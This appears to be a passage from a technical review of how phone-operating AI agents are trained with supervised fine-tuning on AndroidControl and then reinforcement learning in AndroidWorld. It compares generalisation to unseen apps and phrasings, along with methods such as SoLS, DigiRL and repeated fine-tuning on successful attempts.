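The next step is to measure success on each practice task over several attempts, such as eight, because an overall rate would hide which tasks the agent never completes. Eight failures don't prove that the agent can't complete a task, since an agent with a 31% chance of success would still fail all eight attempts about 5% of the time. An agent with a 12% chance would fail 24 straight attempts about as often. Extra attempts are slow because failed attempts usually run to the step limit, so it makes sense to look at the failures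 before running more. If the agent reaches the right page and then types into a field that already contains text, a few demonstrations of clearing the field may help more than further testing.

Rawles and colleagues found that changing the random details in a task can considerably alter an agent's success. Suppose an agent always succeeds when a file name is short and always fails when it is long. Eight attempts with a mix of short and long names would include both successes and failures, which looks promising for GRPO. But if each GRPO group repeats one version of the task, every group would be all successes or all failures. The developer should therefore keep the details fixed within each set of eight attempts when estimating the share of mixed groups, though it is better to vary them when estimating the overall success rate.

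Finally, the whole test needs to be repeated, because an agent's results vary between runs. The early version of Favreau and colleagues' system completed an average of 83.2% of 116 tasks over two runs. It completed 75.9% in both runs and 90.5% in at least one, so the result changed for 17 tasks. Papoudakis and colleagues ran their SFT agent three times and report a success rate of 22.1%, plus or minus 2.7 points (two standard errors). That range reflects repeated tests of one trained model. A second SFT run, with the demonstrations in a different order, could produce a model whose success rate falls outside it, so a developer comparing two SFT methods should train with each more than once.

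## What carries over to different apps and phrasing, and what fails

After SFT on AndroidControl, Papoudakis and colleagues' agent completed 22.1% of the AndroidWorld tasks they used. Nearly all the apps were new to it, the instructions had a different style, and some tasks needed actions it had rarely or never seen. The overall success rate doesn't show how much each of these differences contributed to the failures. AndroidControl's test data can help separate some of them, because it includes unfamiliar apps and tasks while keeping the same annotators, recording software and instruction style.

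### Unfamiliar apps and tasks within AndroidControl

Li and colleagues set aside four groups of recordings for testing. One is a random sample of the same kind of data as the training set, from apps it also covers. The others contain apps, tasks or app categories that are missing from training. The table combines the step accuracies from Li and colleagues with those in *AppVLM*. The first four rows are for models fine-tuned on AndroidControl. M3A and T3A prompt GPT-4o without fine-tuning. M3A uses text and a screenshot, while T3A uses only text.

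| Model | Familiar data | Unseen apps | Unseen tasks | Unseen categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2S, low-level instructions | 83.2% | 78.5% | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| PaLM 2S, high-level instructions | 70.8% | 58.5% | 59.6% | 57.4% |
| AppVLM-base | 73.9% | 65.4% | 65.9% | 65.1% |
| Llama-3 | 65.5% | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| M3A | 60.8% | 60.4% | 59.3% | 60.8% |
| T3A | 56.1% | 54.2% | 55.8% | 56.5% |

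The two GPT-4o agents serve as a control. Their accuracy drops by at most 2 points from familiar to unfamiliar data, so the unfamiliar recordings are not much harder in themselves. The fine-tuned models lose 7 to 13 points with high-level instructions, which suggests that part of what they learned applies only to the apps and tasks they trained on. AppVLM-base leads M3A by 13.1 points on familiar data but by only 5.0 on unseen apps, and Llama-3 goes from 4.7 points ahead of M3A to 3.3 points behind.

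Most of the improvement from SFT carries over to unseen apps. When training data increased from 5 demonstrations to the full set, PaLM 2S gained 43.9 points on familiar data and 32.8 on unseen apps, about three-quarters as much. Some of the gain on unseen apps may come from learning the annotators' habits, such as waiting after opening an app, which raise the score on any AndroidControl recording but are of little use elsewhere.

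A larger LoRA adapter improved accuracy only on familiar data. With the full training set, raising the adapter's rank from 4 to 64 increased PaLM 2S's accuracy on high-level instructions from 65.5% to 70.8% on familiar data, but accuracy on unseen apps barely changed, from 58.7% to 58.5%. The model apparently used the extra capacity to learn details of the training apps. Papoudakis and colleagues also used rank 64, and these results give little reason to expect a smaller adapter would have done worse in AndroidWorld.

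Unseen categories are hardly more difficult than unseen apps, which is surprising because a model trained on several note-taking apps should do better on another one than on an entirely new kind of app. But the three unfamiliar groups share some recordings, which pulls their scores together, so this is weak evidence that training on similar apps doesn't matter.

The scores are probably too low. When *AndroidControl-Curated* (Leung, Xi and Zuo, 2025) corrected ambiguous and wrong entries in the test data, the best models' success on complex tasks rose from about 60% to nearly 75%. If these errors are about equally common in all four groups, the gaps between familiar and unfamiliar data should be more reliable than the scores.

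### How accuracy grows with more demonstrations

Li and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. The columns for unfamiliar data average the three unfamiliar groups.

| Demonstrations | High-level, familiar | High-level, unfamiliar | Low-level, familiar | Low-level, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.6% | 30.4% | 56.4% | 58.2% |
| 100 | 43.3% | 42.3% | 58.6% | 62.1% |
| 1,000 | 57.6% | 51.0% | 72.3% | 70.5% |
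| 10,000 | 69.6% | 57.8% | 81.9% | 75.8% |
| 13,604 (all) | 70.8% | 58.5% | 83.2% | 77.5% |

With 10 or 100 demonstrations, the model does about as well on unfamiliar data as on familiar data, or slightly better, because the training set has too few examples from any one app to give the model an advantage on that app. At around 1,000 demonstrations, the model starts to do worse on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, and the gap is much wider for high-level instructions.

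A low-level instruction such as "set the hours to 6" specifies the next step, so the model mainly has to find the right control. With a high-level instruction, it also has to work out the next step. Li and colleagues' breakdown by action type supports this explanation. At steps where the annotator went back to the previous screen, the fine-tuned model chose to go back 93.7% of the time with low-level instructions and 64.9% with high-level ones. For scrolling, the figures were 90.4% and 70.9%. People rarely mention going back or scrolling when they describe a whole task. The model's ability to find a described control therefore carries over to new apps fairly well, and better than its ability to decide what to do next.

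Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, so Li and colleagues extrapolated to estimate how much data an agent would need.

| Target | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| 95% step accuracy, low-level instructions | 500,000 | 10 million |
| 95% step accuracy, high-level instructions | 1 million | 60 million |
| 95% of five-step high-level tasks completed | 2 million | 150 million |

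The last row requires a step accuracy of 99% ($0.99^5 \approx 0.95$), assuming independent steps and no recovery from mistakes. Unfamiliar data requires 20 to 75 times as many demonstrations as familiar data. At the pace of AndroidControl's annotators, 150 million demonstrations would take one person nearly 200,000 years of work. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning alone may not be enough for high-level tasks in new apps.

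These estimates are rough because the largest training set was thousands of times smaller than the largest one projected. They may also be too optimistic, because on unfamiliar data with high-level instructions, each tenfold increase in demonstrations added less step accuracy than the one before (about 12 points, then 9, then 7). If every further tenfold increase added 7 points, reaching 95% would take about two billion demonstrations. Li and colleagues switched to a larger adapter at 1,000 demonstrations, so the slowdown is hard to measure exactly. On familiar data, the gains stayed between 12 and 14 points.

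Errors in the recordings may also prevent models from reaching 95%, and a projection to 99% assumes almost perfect labels. *GUI-Libra*'s estimate of the error rate implies a ceiling of about 80%. PaLM 2S slightly exceeded that, reaching 83.2% on familiar data with low-level instructions, so either some of the mistakes are predictable or the estimate is too high for these labels.

The projections also apply only to one small model, PaLM 2S, and to more data of the same kind. A better base model or better-chosen demonstrations could improve performance at every amount of data. *Learning with Challenges* (2026) describes synthetic training data adjusted to what is difficult for the model. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on this data scored on average 1.46 times as high as the untuned model on GUI-Odyssey, a dataset with screen sizes and device types absent from training.

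### What already works in AndroidWorld

Papoudakis and colleagues found that, after SFT alone, their agent mostly completed easy tasks that resembled its training data, such as switching Bluetooth or Wi-Fi on and off. Success on system and audio tasks was already high early in RL, and further training added little. Success on tasks involving files, maps and the note-taking app Markor started much lower and rose steeply by the end of RL. Papoudakis and colleagues took the early measurements during the first part of RL, not on the SFT model itself, but they attribute the early successes to SFT.

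Switching on Bluetooth takes few steps, uses a clearly labelled control, and happens in Settings, a Google app. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned model did far better in Google's apps than in others. In a sample of 500 steps, its accuracy with high-level instructions was 82.5% in Google apps and 58.7% in third-party ones. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to better accessibility trees in Google's apps. Poor trees should also make controls harder to find with low-level instructions, which describe each step, but there the gap was only 1.8 points (86.8% versus 85.0%). Much of the difficulty in third-party apps therefore seems to be knowing how the app works. With high-level instructions, the untuned PaLM 2S had a gap of 11.2 points, and fine-tuning roughly doubled it to 23.8, perhaps because Google apps are common in the training data.

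The harder AndroidWorld tasks differ from the Bluetooth task in several ways. One task asks the agent to save a track with several places in a given order in OsmAnd, a third-party maps app. Even a perfect attempt takes 60 steps. Success rates by category can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the app and how much from the length of the task.

A wider range of training data did not help much. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B learned to locate screen elements from 2.3 million screenshots and was then fine-tuned on several agent datasets, including AndroidControl. It completed 23.8% of Papoudakis and colleagues' tasks, 1.7 points more than their own SFT agent, a difference within the margin of error. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B also has a different base model and works from screenshots, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding datasets.

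### Skills missing from the demonstrations

**Clearing a text field.** One AndroidWorld task is to record audio and save it under a given file name. *AppVLM* describes an attempt in which the agent made the recording and opened the save dialog, where the name field already contained text. The agent typed the new name without clearing the field, so the name was added to the existing text, the file got the wrong name, and the attempt failed. To succeed, the agent had to notice the existing text, know that typing would not replace it, and select it with a long press first.

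*AppVLM* traces the mistake to AndroidControl, which has no tasks that require clearing a field. Papoudakis and colleagues describe the same failure in their text-only agent, so screenshots alone don't prevent it. Both papers suggest broader training data as a remedy.

Another task is to copy a given piece of text to the clipboard. Neither agent could do this, and neither had seen it demonstrated. Llama-3 presumably saw the word "clipboard" many times in pretraining, but it had no examples linking the word to actions on a phone. Android has no clipboard button on the home screen, so the agent has to type the text into a field, select it with a long press and tap "Copy". It already knows how to tap and type, but it lacks the plan and the long press.

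Both of these tasks depend on the long press, which has only about 150 training examples. At recorded steps where the annotator used a long press, Li and colleagues' fine-tuned model chose that action 71.4% of the time with high-level instructions. When it did, it picked the right target 60% of the time, so it got about 43% of these steps completely right. If long presses are as rare in the test data, these percentages come from fewer than 20 examples. Still, they suggest that the model can learn to use a long press in situations like those in the recordings, although it didn't learn from them to use one for clearing text.

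Practice in AndroidWorld can sometimes teach the agent the missing skill. After later training on its own successful attempts, the *AppVLM* agent used a long press to delete the old file name and completed the audio task. But it first had to find the right action by chance, and *AppVLM* notes that the same kind of failure persists on tasks the agent has never completed.

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Syntax*, suggest a different reason why SFT agents fail in new apps, which is that SFT rewards only the exact recorded action. An agent that has learned to tap "Delete" may fail on a screen that offers only "Cut", although either button would remove the text. In their method, the model proposes an action, and a language model predicts its effect on the screen. Software compares this with the predicted effect of the recorded action and gives a score $r$ between 0 and 1. The usual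 SFT loss for that step then gets the weight

$$\lambda = 1 - (1 - p)\,r$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded action. If $p = 0.1$ and the proposed action has the right effect ($r = 1$), the weight is only 0.1, so training barely pushes the model towards the recorded action. If the effect is wrong ($r = 0$), the weight is 1, as in ordinary SFT. A second term in the loss makes proposed actions with the right effect more likely. Tang and colleagues report better accuracy and generalisation than existing methods in both recorded and live tests. The method should help when a new app offers another route to the same result. It can't teach the agent to clear a field if no recorded action has that effect.

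### Failures that other demonstrations would not cure

Papoudakis and colleagues list another AndroidWorld task in which the agent opens a web page, presses a button five times, remembers the numbers that appear and enters their product in a form. Their agent's history doesn't include earlier screens, so its input no longer contains the numbers when it reaches the form.

Demonstrations of this task would not help, because each would pair a correct answer, such as 3,360, with an input that lacks the numbers needed to work it out. SFT would therefore train the model to guess. The agent first needs a way to keep the numbers, such as written notes in its history. Demonstrations could then teach it what to write down.

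Missing visual input causes a similar problem. The text-only agent couldn't read recipes from a photograph or solve a maze. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest text recognition software for the recipes, but this wouldn't reveal the maze's layout. For the maze, the agent needs a model that can read images.

| AndroidWorld task | What the agent lacks | Would suitable demonstrations help? |
|---|---|---|
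| Save a recording under a new name | Practice in clearing a field | Yes |
| Copy text to the clipboard | A known sequence of actions | Yes |
| Multiply numbers from earlier screens | The numbers | Only after a change to its history |
| Copy recipes from a photograph | The text in the photograph | Only after a change to its input |
| Save a long track in OsmAnd | Reliability over 60 steps | Partly |

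A demonstration can show the right order of steps in a long task, but small error rates still add up. Three AndroidWorld tasks need more than 30 steps even when done perfectly.

Many of the hardest tasks have several of these problems. Copying recipes from a photograph requires the agent to read the picture and then remember the recipes while working in another app. An agent with image input but no memory would still fail, and its developer could wrongly conclude that image input was useless.

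To diagnose a failure, a developer can show a person exactly what the agent received at the step where it went wrong, including the history and the text or image. If the person can't choose the right action either, the input needs to change. If the right action is obvious to them, demonstrations of that step are worth trying.

Training may also correct some kinds of mistakes more easily than others. *MobileWeave* (2026) categorizes the failures of Qwen3-VL-8B and of a version trained on synthetic phone tasks, across two runs of all 116 AndroidWorld tasks.

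| Cause of failure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the right element | 47 | 36 |
| Finding the right function in the app | 14 | 8 |
| Leaving out or mistaking a detail | 16 | 11 |
| Reasoning and planning | 45 | 42 |
| **All failures** | **122** | **97** |

Planning failures barely changed, which fits the AndroidControl result that the ability to find controls carries over better than the ability to decide what to do. On AndroidLab's tasks, however, they fell from 65 to 47, so training on other tasks can improve planning too.

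### Instructions with different wording

AndroidControl's instructions are wordy and usually name the app, while AndroidWorld's are short commands. A typical command is "Create a new contact for Sofija Alves. Their number is +17168349367." It doesn't name an app or list any steps.

The contrast isn't consistent, though. Several of the AndroidWorld tasks that their agent failed name the app, including the recipe and OsmAnd tasks. The instruction about multiplying numbers is longer than most in AndroidControl and gives the steps in order. So unfamiliar phrasing probably doesn't explain those failures.

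A rephrased instruction can give the same information in different words, or it can give less information. "Make a new contact" and "add someone to my contacts" differ only in wording. The agent has more to work out when the instruction leaves out the app's name or the steps.

Li and colleagues' comparison of high-level and low-level instructions is the closest evidence on how added information affects SFT models. Adding a description of the next step raised step accuracy by 12.4 points on familiar data and by 20.0 points in unseen apps. This suggests that AndroidWorld's brief commands could hurt an SFT agent more in unfamiliar apps than in familiar ones. But the annotators wrote these descriptions while looking at the screen, so the descriptions contain far more guidance than a long instruction for the whole task.

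Detailed instructions for a whole task may help less. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) reports only a modest improvement when GPT-5.4 received menu paths, the order of actions and the exact names of objects for 176 desktop tasks. But GPT-5.4 is a general model and may depend less on a familiar style of instruction than a small model fine-tuned on one dataset.

*ElderBench* (2026) tests phone agents on requests typical of older adults. Agents succeeded less often on indirect requests, which left out the action or described a problem, as in "I can't see it, make it bigger". This is a correlation, and such requests may also involve harder tasks. AndroidWorld's commands are short but direct, so the finding may not apply to them.

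Experiments that change only the wording come from related problems. *BiGrounder* (2026) describes a test with three equally specific paraphrases of the instruction for each of 564 screen elements. It measures whether a model finds the same element every time, not whether an agent completes a task. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a robot-control model succeeded every time when told to "fire up the stove", but only 6% of the time when told to "turn on the stove". The researchers were searching for the largest differences, so this result doesn't show how sensitive such a model usually is.

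None of these experiments isolates the effect of phrasing on a GUI agent after SFT on demonstrations. Both the apps and the phrasing change between AndroidControl and AndroidWorld, so we can't tell how much of the drop in performance comes from each.

A developer could separate them with a fairly small experiment. For each AndroidWorld task, the developer would write a second instruction in AndroidControl's style without adding any information, and a third that also names the app and the main steps. The same SFT agent would then attempt all three versions. With 80 tasks and three attempts at each, the difference between two versions would have a standard error of about 4 points at a success rate near 22%, so the experiment could detect a large effect of wording but not a small one. The developer could also run a test without an emulator by rewriting AndroidControl's test instructions as short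 commands and measuring how much step accuracy falls in familiar and unseen apps.

Removing the difference may be easier than measuring it. A language model could rewrite AndroidControl's 14,548 instructions as short commands, and the developer could train on both versions with the same recorded actions. The main risk is that a rewritten command omits a detail the actions depend on, such as the brand or amount of rice in a shopping task.

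### The same goal in a different app

The best evidence on the effect of the app alone comes from AnyAppBench, a benchmark that Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) built on AndroidWorld in *Same Tasks, Different Apps*. It keeps the instruction, its details and the condition for success fixed and changes only the app. For instance, setting an alarm for 6 pm is the same task in every clock app, although the buttons and the way the app stores alarms differ. The benchmark pairs 100 task templates in 10 categories with 11 apps from AndroidWorld and 41 new ones, for a total of 520 combinations of task and app. For each combination, Tran and colleagues wrote code to check the result and confirmed that a person could complete the task with the actions available to the agents.

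Eleven agents completed an average of 38.7% of tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones, a drop of 11.4 points. Every agent did worse in the new apps, and the strongest dropped the most. On tasks taken from AndroidWorld, for example, Gemini-3.1-Pro fell from 81.1% to 52.1%, while Qwen3-VL-8B fell only from 20.7% to 17.7%.

The average drop was almost the same on tasks that Tran and colleagues wrote themselves, so familiarity with AndroidWorld's tasks doesn't explain it. Familiarity may still explain the results of particular agents. UI-Voyager-4B completed 53.9% of AndroidWorld's tasks in the original apps but 28.6% in new apps. On the newly written tasks, it completed only 23.2% in the original apps. This pattern is what one would expect of an agent trained on AndroidWorld's own tasks and apps.

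The size of the app effect is less certain than the averages suggest. For a typical agent, success varied between new apps with a standard deviation of about 29 points. If the 11 original apps vary as much, the choice of apps alone gives an agent's average over them a standard error of about 9 points. Tran and colleagues report a confidence interval of 9.1 to 14.1 points for the drop, but this is probably too narrow because they resampled individual results rather than whole apps. The new apps may also be harder, even for an agent unfamiliar with both sets. AndroidControl's comparison includes GPT-4o agents as a check on this, but AnyAppBench has no similar control.

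AnyAppBench doesn't isolate the effect of SFT because its agents include general models, models trained specifically to operate apps, and systems with separate planning and memory. Tran and colleagues note that the training data of many of these agents is unknown, so a "new" app may be familiar to some. The 11.4-point drop is evidence that changing the app can matter a great deal when the wording stays the same, but subtracting it from an SFT agent's losses in AndroidWorld wouldn't give the effect of phrasing. Online RL doesn't remove the difficulty with new apps either. *CoAdapt-GUI* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that gained 26.1 points on new versions of its training tasks but only 8.3 in unseen apps.

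Tran and colleagues also tested giving five agents a short list of sub-goals, which Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote from each instruction without seeing the app. In five app categories, including contacts and maps, the list raised success from 37.8% to 40.9%, with gains of 6.2 points in the original apps and 2.3 points in the new ones. In the other five, including notes and calendars, it lowered success from 18.3% to 14.8%. AndroidControl's low-level instructions helped most in unseen apps, but the people who wrote them could see which buttons the app had.

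## Starting reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned agent

Papoudakis and colleagues fine-tuned an agent on AndroidControl, and before RL it could complete about 18 of their 80 AndroidWorld tasks. After 15,000 practice attempts, it completed about 41. Three other RL methods reached 23 to 31 with the same starting agent and number of attempts. The methods differed mainly in how they used the agent's few successes and many failures.

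### How rare successes multiply

If the 15,000 attempts were spread evenly, each task got about 188. An agent with a 1 in 200 chance of completing a task on each attempt would have a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. With a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt, that falls to 17%.

After a success, RL raises the probability of every action in that attempt. Small improvements at each step compound over a whole task. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the agent chooses correctly 70% of the time, so it succeeds in 3% of attempts. Raising its accuracy to 80% raises its success rate to 11%. RL then has almost four times as many successful attempts to reinforce.

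RL reinforces mistakes in the same way. If a successful attempt includes a needless detour, the detour earns the same reward as the useful steps. Papoudakis and colleagues warn that lucky early successes can make their method settle on a poor way of doing a task, and that the agent's behaviour may swing back and forth if the same action succeeds only sometimes.

### How failures can damage the agent

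When an attempt fails, RL usually lowers the probability of every token the agent wrote during it. Because probabilities add up to one, other tokens must become more likely, possibly including some that don't belong in any valid action.

*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives how the change is distributed. A language model gives each possible next token $v$ a score $z_v$, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

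$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If the agent has just written token $y$ in a failed attempt, an update of size $\eta$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\eta\,p_v \quad \text{for every other token } v$$

The most likely alternatives therefore get the largest increases. The table applies the formula to a point where the agent must name an action type, with an exaggerated update of $\eta = 1$.

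| Next token | Before | After a penalty on "click" | After a penalty on "scroll" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "click" | 70% | 58.3% | 89.3% |
| "scroll" | 25% | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| "long-press" | 1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| All tokens that name no action | 4% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

A penalty on "click", the model's first choice, mostly benefits "scroll", but it also makes an invalid action slightly more likely. A penalty on "scroll" makes the model much more committed to "click", and the chance of trying a long press falls by more than a third. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) discusses this "squeezing effect" and argues that it narrows exploration. For small updates, very unlikely tokens gain probability if

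$$p_y(1-p_y) > \sum_{v \neq y} p_v^2$$

and lose it if the inequality is reversed. Penalties can therefore either weaken the action format or reduce the variety of the agent's attempts, depending on which token they fall on.

Penalizing a failed attempt also penalizes its brackets and field names, which puts the format at risk. Where the format allows only one token, any probability that token loses goes to invalid tokens. If the model gives the correct bracket a probability of 0.999, the penalty on its logit is only $0.001\eta$. But the penalty grows as the probability falls, so the damage can accelerate.

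These changes would cancel out on average if the agent had unlimited fresh samples and every possible token received the same penalty. They may not cancel out for a phone agent, which learns from small batches of slow, expensive steps. Failed attempts also often share their opening steps with successful ones, so penalizing a failure can penalize steps that lead to success. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that penalties in GRPO can leave correct answers barely more likely than before, or less likely.

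In a strong counterexample from mathematics, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only by penalizing its wrong answers. The model improved whether it had one attempt at each problem or 256, and with 256 it did better than models trained with PPO or GRPO. Training only on right answers improved its first attempts, but with more than eight attempts it solved fewer problems than the original model. Zhu and colleagues explain that penalizing wrong answers shifted probability to other plausible answers that the model could already produce.

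That explanation may not apply to a phone agent whose alternatives are also wrong. The training batches also differ, since Zhu and colleagues sampled 8,192 answers per round, while each of the eight parallel processes in Papoudakis and colleagues' run collected only 100 steps before training. Still, the mathematics result is a reason to be cautious about learning only from successes, which can make an agent more reliable on a few tasks but less likely to discover how to do others.

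### How SoLS works

SoLS (Succeed or Learn Slowly) lets the agent learn fully from successful attempts but limits how much failed ones can change it. Training repeats the following steps.

1. **Collect new steps.** Each process runs its emulator until it has 100 new steps.
2. **Estimate the chance of success.** A small extra layer on the language model, called the critic, predicts the probability $V(s)$ of completing the task from the current screen and history.
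3. **Compare the result with the estimate.** The advantage of each action is $A = R - V(s)$, where $R$ is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed.
4. **Add old successes.** The software adds 50 stored steps from earlier successful attempts to the 100 new ones.
5. **Update the agent.** Actions with a positive advantage get a full update. Actions with a negative advantage get one only if their probability has stayed close to its value when the agent chose them.
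6. **Update the critic.** Training reduces the squared difference between its estimates and the actual results.

If the critic estimates a 20% chance of success, every action from that point has an advantage of 0.8 if the attempt succeeds and −0.2 if it fails. An action therefore counts as "better than expected" whenever the attempt succeeds, even if the action was a mistake. On a task that the agent almost always fails, the critic's estimate $V(s)$ approaches zero, so failures change the policy little, while a rare success has an advantage close to 1.

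The update depends on the ratio between an action's current probability, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, and its probability when the agent chose it, $\pi_b(a \mid s)$. SoLS moves the weights in the direction

$$A\,\frac{\nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)} \quad \text{if } A > 0 \ \text{ or } \ 0.8 \le \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)} \le 1.2$$

and makes no change based on that action otherwise.

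PPO also limits updates when this ratio moves too far from 1, but it applies the limit to successes too. Suppose the agent had a 10% chance of choosing an action that led to success. When PPO trains on that step again, it stops raising the action's probability at 12%. SoLS can raise it well beyond that, which makes old successes much more useful to SoLS than to PPO, although the updates shrink as the critic's estimate rises.

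For failures, PPO and SoLS both stop lowering an action's probability once it has fallen by a fifth. But if the probability has risen by more than a fifth since the agent chose the action, PPO still lowers it, while SoLS leaves it unchanged.

This restriction is looser than one would expect from the name "Learn Slowly". A new step should start with a ratio of 1, so its first update can apply the full penalty. The limit matters only after earlier updates have changed the probabilities, and with 150 steps and a batch size of 64, each process makes only about three updates per round.

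### Replaying successful steps

Successful Transition Replay stores up to 50 recent successful steps for each task. That is roughly four successful attempts, since the average practice attempt had about 13 steps. Once the store is full, each new step replaces the oldest one, so the examples stay fairly close to the agent's current behavior.

Replay lets a rare success contribute to many later updates, whereas without it a process would train on the success once and then discard it. The software also draws the same number of steps from each task, so a task the agent has completed only a few times can supply as many replayed steps as an easy one. But replay can't help with a task the agent has never completed, because the store for that task is empty.

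Each of the eight processes keeps its own store. If one process completes a hard task, the others can benefit from the resulting change to the model but can't replay the successful steps. Sharing one store might therefore help when successes are very rare.

### Four RL methods with the same starting agent

Papoudakis and colleagues compared SoLS with three other methods, including advantage actor-critic (A2C) and DigiRL, an earlier method for phone agents. Like SoLS, A2C uses a critic, but it applies penalties in full. DigiRL trains only on actions that its critic scores as helpful. Overall rates are given with a margin of two standard errors.

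| Training after SFT | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 22.1% ± 2.7 |
| PPO, without replay | 53.7% | 8.3% | 6.3% | 28.3% ± 0.7 |
| A2C with replay | 52.8% | 17.9% | 2.1% | 32.1% ± 0.7 |
| DigiRL with replay | 55.6% | 32.1% | 12.5% | 38.8% ± 0.0 |
| SoLS with replay | 68.5% | 40.5% | 16.6% | 51.3% ± 1.2 |

PPO improved the agent almost entirely on easy tasks, where it already had many successes to learn from. SoLS also raised success on medium tasks from 9.5% to 40.5%. Hard tasks remained difficult for every method. Success improved most on tasks involving files, maps and Markor.

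The comparison between SoLS and A2C is the best evidence for limiting penalties. Both methods use replay and treat successes the same way, but SoLS scored 19 points higher. DigiRL, which ignores actions that its critic rates as unhelpful, scored between the two. This suggests that failures contain useful information, but that learning from them without limits is worse than ignoring them. The DigiRL comparison is weaker evidence because DigiRL also differs from SoLS in other ways.

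PPO is at a disadvantage in the table because it lacks replay. Adding replay improved PPO, but SoLS without replay still did better, roughly matching DigiRL with replay. Limiting penalties and replaying successes therefore both seem to help.

The error margins come from testing each trained agent three times, so they don't cover differences between training runs. The rates by difficulty also don't quite match the overall rates. Other agents' scores imply there were 36 easy, 28 medium and 16 hard tasks. With that mix, SoLS's rates average 48.3% rather than the reported 51.3%, and A2C's average 30.4% rather than 32.1%. SoLS still has the highest success rate by a wide margin.

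Reinforcement learning and testing used the same 80 task templates, with random details such as names and numbers. The gain from 22.1% to 51.3% therefore measures improvement on familiar kinds of task, not performance on new ones. Papoudakis and colleagues also warn that if SFT leaves the agent badly wrong about some type of action, SoLS may struggle to correct it, because the limit on penalties preserves the agent's mistakes along with its useful behaviour.

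### Repeated fine-tuning on successful attempts

A simpler approach is to discard failed attempts and apply the ordinary SFT loss to the successful ones. *AppVLM* does this in rounds, starting from a model fine-tuned on AndroidControl. The agent attempts each task several times at a high sampling temperature, then makes extra attempts at tasks it has completed fewer than ten times. Software collects the successful attempts, and fine-tuning on them produces the agent for the next round.

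Successful attempts often contain mistakes, especially in early rounds. When two consecutive screenshots are identical, the software deletes the earlier step, since its action changed nothing on the screen. It also repeats examples from tasks with few successes so that easy tasks don't dominate the data.

| Training | AndroidWorld success | AndroidControl step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on AndroidControl | 11.4% | 73.9% |
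| After round 1 | 17.9% | 72.5% |
| After round 2 | 23.2% | 71.0% |
| After round 3 | 30.5% | 66.0% |
| After round 4 | 35.0% | 64.3% |
| Original SFT model retrained on all successes | 37.8% | 69.0% |

The final agent starts from the original SFT model rather than the round-four agent, and is fine-tuned once on all the successful attempts collected so far. *AppVLM* suggests that the round-four agent had started to overfit to simple tasks. This is plausible because each round adds to the dataset, so successes from the first round, probably on easy tasks, enter training four times.

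The evidence that retraining improved live success is weak. With 82 tasks and three attempts at each, 37.8% is only seven more successes than 35.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain. But retraining clearly preserved more of what the model had learned from AndroidControl, with a step accuracy of 69.0% instead of 64.3%.

Part of the drop in AndroidControl accuracy comes from how waits are scored, not from forgetting. Annotators recorded waits after opening an app, but the new training data contains few of them, so the agent learns to skip them, and skipped waits count as mistakes.

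This effect could be large. AndroidControl demonstrations average about five and a half steps, so one wait in each would make up 18% of all steps. A model that switched from always waiting to never waiting could lose up to 18 points without becoming any worse at using a phone. The actual drop by round four was 9.6 points. Rescoring the models without the waits would show how much of that drop came from forgetting.

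Some of the loss may be real, though. The final agent lost 4.9 points on familiar AndroidControl data and 3.2 on unseen apps, tasks and categories. If waits are equally common in all these groups, they can't explain why the loss was larger on familiar data. The agent may have lost some knowledge of the apps in its original training data.

Mixing some AndroidControl demonstrations into each round might reduce forgetting, but *AppVLM* uses only the new attempts. Developers using RL often instead penalize the model for moving away from the SFT model, which protects existing skills but can slow the learning of new ones.

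### Practising on recordings

An agent can also practise on recorded demonstrations before it uses live emulators. Lu and colleagues trained an agent this way after SFT. The procedure is the same as in their own-history test, except that the software replaces the first mismatched action with the recorded one, so the attempt ends at the second mismatch.

The reward gives 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.4 for the right type of action and 0.5 for a full match. Matching later steps also adds to the reward for earlier ones. After SFT and this training, the agent completed 34.0% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 21.7% after SFT alone. It completed 30.0% when the software ended each training attempt at the first mismatch instead of replacing the action, but with 116 tasks, that 4-point difference could be noise.

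This kind of practice doesn't require a live phone and gives feedback at every step. It could prepare an agent for live RL, but the agent never sees what happens after a wrong tap, so it can't learn to recover from its own errors.

### When practice tasks match the demonstrations

An earlier paper on phone agents, *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), started with a 1.3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on demonstrations from the Android in the Wild dataset. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks from the same dataset, including web shopping and searches for information.

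Training began with the useful actions from about 500 attempts by the SFT agent. The agent then made about 1,000 more attempts during online training. One critic estimated how likely the agent was to complete each task, so that training could favour successes on tasks the agent usually failed. A second critic estimated the chance of success at each step, so that training could select the actions that seemed to help.

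Success rose from 17.7% after SFT to 67.2% after RL on unseen web shopping instructions, and from 14.6% to 71.9% on the more general tasks. Imitating successful attempts, as in AppVLM, reached 57.8% and 61.5%, respectively. Each test had 96 instructions, so these rates have a standard error of up to about 5 points, but the improvement over SFT is far too large to be due to chance.

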